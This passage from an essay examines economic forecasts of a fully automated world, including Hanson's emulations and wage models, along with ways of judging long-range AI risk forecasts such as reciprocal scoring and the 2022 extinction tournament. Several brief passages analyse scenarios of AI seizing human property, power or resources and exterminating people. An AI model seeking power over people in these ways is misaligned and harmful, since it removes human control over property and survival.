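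Their remedy is a progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide because investors could easily move robot factories to any country that did not tax them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* argues that a small share of rising output would be enough to compensate workers. For example, if wages were 1 per cent of output, transferring another 1 per cent to workers would double their incomes, so the difficulty would be political rather than financial.

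Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that labour's share can rise or fall a long way without reaching zero. In the usual model, growing wealth drives it to zero only if investors never stop adding capital. If investors wanted a 3 per cent annual return for postponing spending, and AI hardware lost 30 per cent of its value each year as better models came out, each new machine would have to earn 33 per cent of its price a year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, investment would level off, perhaps with 70 or 80 per cent of income going to capital.

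A return of 33 per cent is very high today, but a robot factory that could build a copy of itself in a year would earn far more. The objection also leaves out land. In the Economic Forces model, any income that doesn't go to capital goes to workers. If a shortage of land stops the robots from multiplying, much of that income would go to landowners instead. Trammell and Patel themselves presume that natural resources, which now earn about 5 per cent of income, would earn all of it once solar panels and robot factories had filled the world. So the objection is a good reason to doubt that machine owners will receive all income, but a weaker reason to expect workers to keep much of it.

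Economic Forces also argues that the tax would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax. If a government takes half of their returns, they invest only in machines that earn at least 10 per cent before tax. They fund fewer machines, and wages fall wherever workers need machines to be productive. This is a serious problem for a tax during the transition, but it matters much less in Restrepo's final state, where a worker's pay no longer depends on how much computing exists.

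### The Age of Em

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* is the most detailed attempt to describe such a world. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer, and that this becomes the first cheap form of human-level AI. He calls the copies "ems", short for emulations. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he had concluded from the same premise that wages would fall while total wealth rose.

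An em thinks like the person it was copied from, so Hanson can apply what social scientists know about people and avoid the usual difficulty of predicting an alien mind. Three of his conclusions illustrate this approach.

Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage would fall to the cost of renting its hardware, plus its share of the cost of training, plus the cost of getting two suitable ems to compete for the job. If training an em as a tax lawyer costs $1 million and employers make a million copies, training adds only $1 to the cost of each, and the copies earn little more than the rent on their hardware. Ems would therefore work most of the time for wages near subsistence.

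Ems would also live in a few very dense cities. According to an interview with Hanson published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, they would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. A light-speed signal crosses a city 30 kilometres wide in a ten-thousandth of a second, which would seem like a tenth of a second to such an em. A signal from London to New York would seem to take 19 seconds, which is too slow for conversation.

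Most ems would exist only briefly. Employers with a few hours of extra work could copy an em that already knew the job, then end or retire the copy when the work was done. According to the summary on the website of *The Age of Em*, most ems would have a subjective age of 50 or more, when they are near their most productive.

Some reviewers doubted that brains could be emulated. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson quotes the physicist Richard Jones, who argued that because brains evolved, they need not have a layer, like the software on a computer, that engineers can copy without copying every molecule. Hanson replied that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains. The leading AI systems of 2026 are not copies of brains, so ems look less likely to come first than they did in 2016. The conclusion that cheap copying would hold down pay applies to any kind of AI worker, but a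 peak age of 50 makes sense only for one modelled on a human.

Another objection is that a forecast with so many details must contain many mistakes. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, tested this by checking five randomly chosen pages. *Caplan Audits Age of Em* reports his verdict that Hanson was 80 per cent wrong. Hanson set aside four of Caplan's 23 quotations and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 per cent. Half of these came from one dispute about which people employers would copy. Caplan thought they would copy the most docile, "robot-like" people, while Hanson thought they would copy the most productive, who he said are not robot-like. Without this dispute, the figure falls to about 31 per cent.

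Nobody can check either economist's claims against a real em, so the audit measures only how far the two disagree. It still shows that errors in a detailed forecast need not be independent, because one mistaken assumption can make many conclusions wrong, and fixing that assumption can correct them together.

Critics also questioned whether present economics would still apply. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan rejected Hanson's claim that the economy would double every month, arguing that zoning laws and shortages of materials could easily prevent it. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. He added that economists already apply their theories to distant societies with very different technology.

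This is a reasonable defence of supply and demand, which requires little more than buyers who can choose between sellers. It is less convincing for conclusions that depend on human habits. The journalist Sarah O'Connor, for instance, found it old-fashioned to expect male ems to prefer females with signs of youth and fertility. Hanson had cited research on human mating, but ems don't reproduce that way. Economists also have no records of ems to check their conclusions against, as they do for their account of medieval farming.

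Hanson aimed to show how much anyone can say about the em era if it comes, without claiming that it must. He asked Caplan to judge the book by what academics generally accept, given its assumptions. By that standard, a critic has to point to better research, not just call the result strange.

### What the models hold fixed

The models change the technology but leave most of society as it is, assuming that courts protect property, firms compete, governments keep order, and people go on wanting roughly what they want now. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on assumptions that their authors have not stated or even noticed.

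Each assumption affects the results. Without competition, a single owner of all the world's computers could pay workers less than the value of the computing they save. A government could raise wages by law, as Hanson accepts. Restrepo's conclusion that labour's share of income tends to zero depends most on the assumption about human demand. If people always spend a fifth of their income on things they value only because a person does them, such as live music, workers receive about a fifth of all income however much computing there is. Their wages then grow as fast as the economy.

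Restrepo doubts that people would be so loyal. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a team of superhuman experts were available at any hour. His argument is persuasive for therapy and medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for a concert or a football match, where the performers are part of what the audience pays for.

Property rights matter even more, because almost all human income depends on them once wages are a tiny share of it. Hanson expects people to live comfortably on their investments, like retirees. He calls it "a reasonable hope" that ems would not rob or kill humans, since ems would rely on the same laws and might have social ties to them.

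Caplan replied that because ems think so fast, the law has much more time to break down in each human year. He estimated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40 per cent per human year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 of their years, there would be 40 generations a year, and the chance would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). That is still far too high for people who would rely on their property through a long retirement. In a 2016 comment on Econlib, Hanson said he had meant to put the chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year at 30 per cent "at most".

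The same weakness affects Trammell and Patel's forecast. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI does everything while property law stays the same. A reader commenting on *Capital in the 22nd Century* adds that one reason states protect people is that they need them to staff offices and armies, and that this need would disappear at about the same time as wages lost their importance. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could still do great damage, for example with biological weapons. The reader replies that this threat would give a state run by machines a reason to get rid of ordinary people.

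If human owners lost their property, they would have only their wages to live on. Those wages are above zero in Restrepo's model, but the machines' new owners would also bid for the land where people live and grow food.

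## Judging answers that cannot yet be checked

Nobody can check what economists predict about a fully automated world until such a world exists. People normally judge forecasters by scoring their past predictions, most often with the Brier score, the squared error that Tetlock used. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. If she reports 70 per cent, her expected score is

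0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Her expected score is 0.25 whether she exaggerates and reports 90 per cent or plays safe and reports 50 per cent. Lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

Scoring a forecast works only if somebody later establishes what happened and the forecaster cares about the score. A prize of $100 paid in 2100 is worth less than $3 today if money can earn 5 per cent a year, and a takeoff might make money worthless. Extinction would leave nobody to award the prize. A forecaster who thinks extinction has a 20 per cent chance, but knows she will be scored only if people survive, does best by reporting zero. Organisers could score her on nearer events instead, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) warns that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

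### Predicting other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed comparing people's forecasts with one another instead of with the outcome. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. People earn more the closer their predictions are to that median.

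If a forecaster predicting another group's answer expects that group to look for the truth, her best guess at the truth is also her best guess at their answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a stable Schelling point, meaning an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

People can also agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. Each does best by matching whatever number the others choose. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious research, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they have to do it too to match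 her.

A mathematical version of the argument has each forecaster choose a forecast f that makes this sum as small as possible:

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²

Here θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for agreement. Her best forecast is an average of her estimates of θ and f̄, weighted by α and π. In the model, each person has only one piece of evidence, which is unbiased and independent of everyone else's. Her two estimates are therefore equal, and a larger prize encourages more research without distorting her forecast.

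Real forecasters have often read the same things, so the method can reward them for guessing the common view. Suppose a well-known report puts some risk at 5 per cent. After her own research, a forecaster believes it is 1 per cent, but she expects the others to average 4 per cent. If α and π are equal, she should report 2.5 per cent. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 4 per cent.

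Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting accurate forecasters, who should expect less bias from one another, and putting them in large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding some obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Large teams therefore work well for a fact in an untranslated article, but they help less with an original argument about superintelligence, which other people might not think of, or might read and reject.

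In June 2021, 1,284 people tested the method by forecasting ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One randomly chosen group competed for $100 prizes by trying to match the real outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third was told that the prizes would be awarded at random. The median error score, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. The superforecasters scored −0.87. On a measure that also covered people's estimates of their own uncertainty, the first group did slightly better than the second.

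So reciprocal scoring reduced accuracy little, if at all, in this test. But anyone could look up recent case counts and oil prices, so the same research helped people predict both the outcome and the panel's forecast. That may not hold for a question about 2150, on which nobody has data.

In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters used reciprocal scoring on a question that nobody could ever fully check. They predicted American deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change the total. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. The median of both teams' forecasts was about 280,000 deaths for 2020, but the official count was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Agreement between independent teams is therefore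 weak evidence that they are right.

The forecasters' rankings may have been more accurate than their totals. They ranked banning large gatherings among the least effective policies, and later studies supported this. But they also ranked stay-at-home orders as the best single policy, and later studies found only weak evidence for those. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

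Karger and colleagues told the forecasters to assume that the government imposed each policy immediately, because an ordinary conditional forecast can mislead. Someone who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths if the government makes them compulsory, since it would be most likely to do so in a severe outbreak. In the same way, a forecaster who doesn't think an emergency treaty on AI would be dangerous might still think extinction more likely if governments sign one, because they would probably do so only after a serious scare.

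### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

Forecasters can also look for events in the next few years that would change their estimate of a distant outcome. Suppose someone puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 per cent. She thinks a certain kind of accident has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030 and would raise her estimate to 13 per cent. For her numbers to be consistent, her estimate must fall to 3 per cent if no such accident happens. She has a 20 per cent chance of moving her estimate by 8 points and an 80 per cent chance of moving it by 2, which averages 3.2 points. Another event might raise her estimate to 90 per cent but have only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Learning whether it had happened would move her estimate by less than 0.2 points on average, so a question about the accident is much more useful.

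In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their minds about extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts. A conditional tree arranges such questions into branches, each showing the forecast that would follow from a particular answer.

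The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One was whether AI systems would cause any of several large losses of liberty, such as at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens being prevented from taking part in a national election.

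The best question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, had 6.3 per cent of the maximum possible value. The best of the popular questions had 0.28 per cent. Answering any one of these questions would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about 2100. The estimates came from only eight people, who made them quickly and may not change their minds as they expect.

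The events cannot show whether the forecaster was right to connect them with extinction. If the accident happens and she raises her estimate to 13 per cent, we learn that she follows her own reasoning, but not whether 13 per cent is correct. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* discusses another difficulty. People who disagree may be thinking in different terms, so a question that is central to one person's reasoning may play no part in another's.

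### Finding errors without waiting

Some forecasts are certain to be partly wrong. Suppose someone gives a 60 per cent chance that humans will be extinct by 2150 and, when asked separately, a 60 per cent chance that they will not. Her two Brier scores will add up to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whether or not humans survive. Giving 50 per cent to each would produce 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so we already know that she could have done better. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any set of probabilities that contradict one another, there is a consistent set that gets a better Brier score in every possible outcome.

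Several checks follow from the same rules. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2040 than by 2050. A detailed story can't be more likely than one of its parts. If someone gives probabilities for an outcome both with and without a takeoff, her overall probability must lie between the two. Tetlock's forecasters came close to failing such a check when they raised their probabilities too little as the forecast period grew from 5 years to 25.

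These checks can expose a bad forecast, but passing them doesn't show that a forecast is good. Someone who is certain that the Moon will turn into cheese next year would pass them all if she made her other beliefs consistent with that one.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute combined several of these methods in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, the participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030 and gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

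The table gives median forecasts about AI. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
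| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had hoped the two groups would converge once they combined their knowledge and skill. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be checked soon. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term.

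The format may also have been to blame. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* complained that they argued through written threads and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were not a random sample either. Forty-two per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

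Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, seemed to favour the lower estimates. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median probability of 0.24 per cent to extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters also outscored experts overall. But Hadshar explains that they were better only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. Their higher scores may therefore be unrelated to how well they predict the future.

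Consistency checks raise doubts about the very small estimates. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent when it asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds, a difference of almost six orders of magnitude. The two versions also gave different examples as guidance. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

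In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1 per cent if artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. Their median for extinction from AI, without that condition, was 0.225 per cent. To hold both views consistently, a person could give such AI at most a 22.5 per cent chance of arriving by 2070. At 30 per cent, for example, the risk from that scenario alone would be 0.3 per cent. A low estimate of risk can therefore depend heavily on an unstated belief about dates, though these figures don't prove that any participant was inconsistent, because medians combine different people's answers and the survey question covered extinction from any cause.

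If humanity survives to 2100, that will barely settle whether the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent or the experts' 3 per cent was the better estimate of extinction risk. The two forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.00001 and 0.0009, both close to the perfect score of 0. Survival is only about 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' figure as on the experts'.

### Why the two sides disagreed

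The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

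The concerned group and the sceptics mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group gave most weight to questions about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the right goals. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and harm that AI had already done. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. If several years of progress produced no such abilities, the concerned group would worry less.

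This partly explains why months of argument achieved so little. A sceptic who waits for demonstrations has no reason to change her mind over another theoretical argument, however good it is. Waiting is sensible for most risks, because people can learn from small accidents, but it is dangerous if the first clear demonstration is the catastrophe itself, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average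 probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

The AI results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on slow progress, but a much weaker reason to prefer any particular probability of extinction, including the experts'. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and experts were further off on some questions outside AI. In 2024, for example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The institute also found no link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

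The next large group of questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### The cost of detail

Suppose a story about the future has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. For the story to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of just over 93 per cent.

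Adding details to a prediction cannot make it more probable, but people often feel that it does, because details make a story easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 at a conference of professional forecasters. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although every future that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one.

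Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also give an answer that is too low. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power in harmful ways by 2070. Hadshar lists his four steps, to which he gave these probabilities: 65 per cent that people could build sufficiently capable systems, 80 per cent that there would be strong incentives to use them, 40 per cent that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 65 per cent that some of the systems would then seek power with serious consequences. The product is about 14 per cent. Adding ten points to every step raises it to 25 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 6. Slightly underestimating every step therefore makes the final answer far too low, and the error grows with the number of steps. Some outcomes can also happen in many ways, so a low probability for one route doesn't show that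 the outcome is unlikely.

Scenario writers reply that a detailed scenario can be useful without being probable. A fire drill might assume that a fire starts in the kitchen at ten on a Tuesday morning. That exact fire will almost certainly never happen, but the drill may reveal a locked exit that would matter in any fire. A scenario about AI could similarly reveal that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre in an emergency. This is a good defence of *AI 2027* and *The Age of Em* as exercises, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether they will come true. A vivid scenario can also make people prepare for its details and neglect everything else.

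### Tests for a speculative answer

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had collected predicted dates for human-level AI, worked with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on a way to judge AI predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They sort predictions by type of claim, such as a date or a scenario, and by method, such as a causal model, an extrapolation or expert judgement. They then look for unstated assumptions and ask what evidence could count against the prediction.

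The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers expected ten people to make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The organisers were among the people best qualified to judge, but they had little experience of how hard those problems were.

Readers can judge an answer about the world after a takeoff by asking what it assumes, whether it is a bound or a story, and what could count against it before the takeoff begins. A bound holds whatever happens, while a story is true only if particular events occur. The table applies these tests to four sample answers.

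| Answer | What it assumes | Kind of answer | What could count against it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal outruns light | Relativity holds wherever anyone sends a signal | Bound | A faster signal that other laboratories can reproduce |
| Wages fall to machine cost | Machines can do every job, employers compete, and customers don't care who does the work | Conditional forecast | Employers go on paying people more in jobs that machines do equally well |
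| A swarm of collectors surrounds the Sun by 2200 | Somebody wants the energy, nobody prevents it, and industry grows fast enough | Story with a date | Little, except slow growth as the date approaches |
| People in 2150 are happy | People still exist, and much else that the answer leaves out | Story without a mechanism | Nothing definite |

Attempts to refute the claim about light have failed. In 2011, physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. They later traced this result to a badly connected cable. The claim is the only one of the four answers that we can state with great confidence, but we can infer little from it about how anyone will live.

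The claim about wages should cover only work whose buyers don't care who does it, which leaves out live music and professional sport. Even then, "machine cost" could be more than people earn now, as it is in Restrepo's model. With those corrections, the claim is a useful answer, and economists can start testing parts of it in whichever jobs machines take over first.

The claim about the Sun combines three statements that deserve very different levels of confidence. Known physics seems to allow a swarm of solar collectors. Whether anyone would build one depends on their goals and on whether a rival or a government stops them. The date depends on how fast energy use grows. Human energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. Doing that by 2200 means doubling every four years, or growing about 19 per cent a year from now on. If the rapid growth starts only in 2100,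 it has to average about 36 per cent a year. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may accept those growth rates, but should say that the date depends on them.

The claim about happiness sounds the most modest but is the hardest to assess, because it leaves open who counts as a person, how anyone would measure happiness and why people would be happy. There is already some evidence against the idea that wealth would make them happy. Average reported happiness in the United States has changed little since the early 1970s, while income per person has more than doubled. A better explanation would be that if people can safely adjust their own moods, few will choose to be miserable. That is still speculative, but researchers could learn something about it by studying how people use current drugs and therapies.

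### Acting without a forecast

People have to make some decisions before they can get a good forecast. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research organisation RAND, describes a method for making such decisions, now called robust decision-making. Planners use computers to test a policy in a very large number of possible futures, find those in which it fails, and change the policy so that it fails in fewer of them. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none.

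Suppose a government can spend a sum on retraining workers, spend it on a fund that pays every citizen a dividend, or split it equally between the two. The benefit of each option, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, depends on how quickly machines replace workers.

| Policy | Slow automation | Fast automation | Largest shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Citizens' fund | 4 | 9 | 5 |
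| Half of each | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The mixed policy is never much worse than the best alternative, and it has the highest expected benefit if the chance of slow automation is anywhere between 40 and 75 per cent. The government doesn't need a precise forecast, but it does need some reason to think that the probability lies in that range. The table is no help if the future turns out to be one the government didn't consider, such as one where machines seize the fund.

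In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They consider estimates of the probability of extinction too unreliable to guide policy, and expect AI to change society over decades. They therefore want governments to improve society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, for example by strengthening computer security and collecting reports of accidents. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a failure by those few could then affect everyone.

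Better computer security is worth having whether the attacker is a superintelligence or a person, so much of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice requires no view about the singularity. But resilience depends on people surviving a shock and having time to respond, so it offers little protection against extinction or a permanent seizure of power. Narayanan and Kapoor can put less weight on those cases because they expect slow change, which means their policy still depends partly on a forecast.

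The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for preparing in advance in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a treaty that took five years to negotiate would arrive after fifty years' worth of change. They argue against leaving all such problems to future superintelligent advisers, because some decisions will come before those advisers exist and some early choices may be irreversible. Their examples include who controls the most powerful AI systems, who may claim resources in space, and what rights digital minds should have.

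Preparing early also has a drawback, since the people who write the rules know less than those who will live under them. The Outer Space Treaty came into force in 1967, almost two years before anyone walked on the Moon. Negotiators did not need to know when people would settle other worlds to agree that no country could claim one. But they left unclear whether a company may own what it mines there, and governments still disagree.
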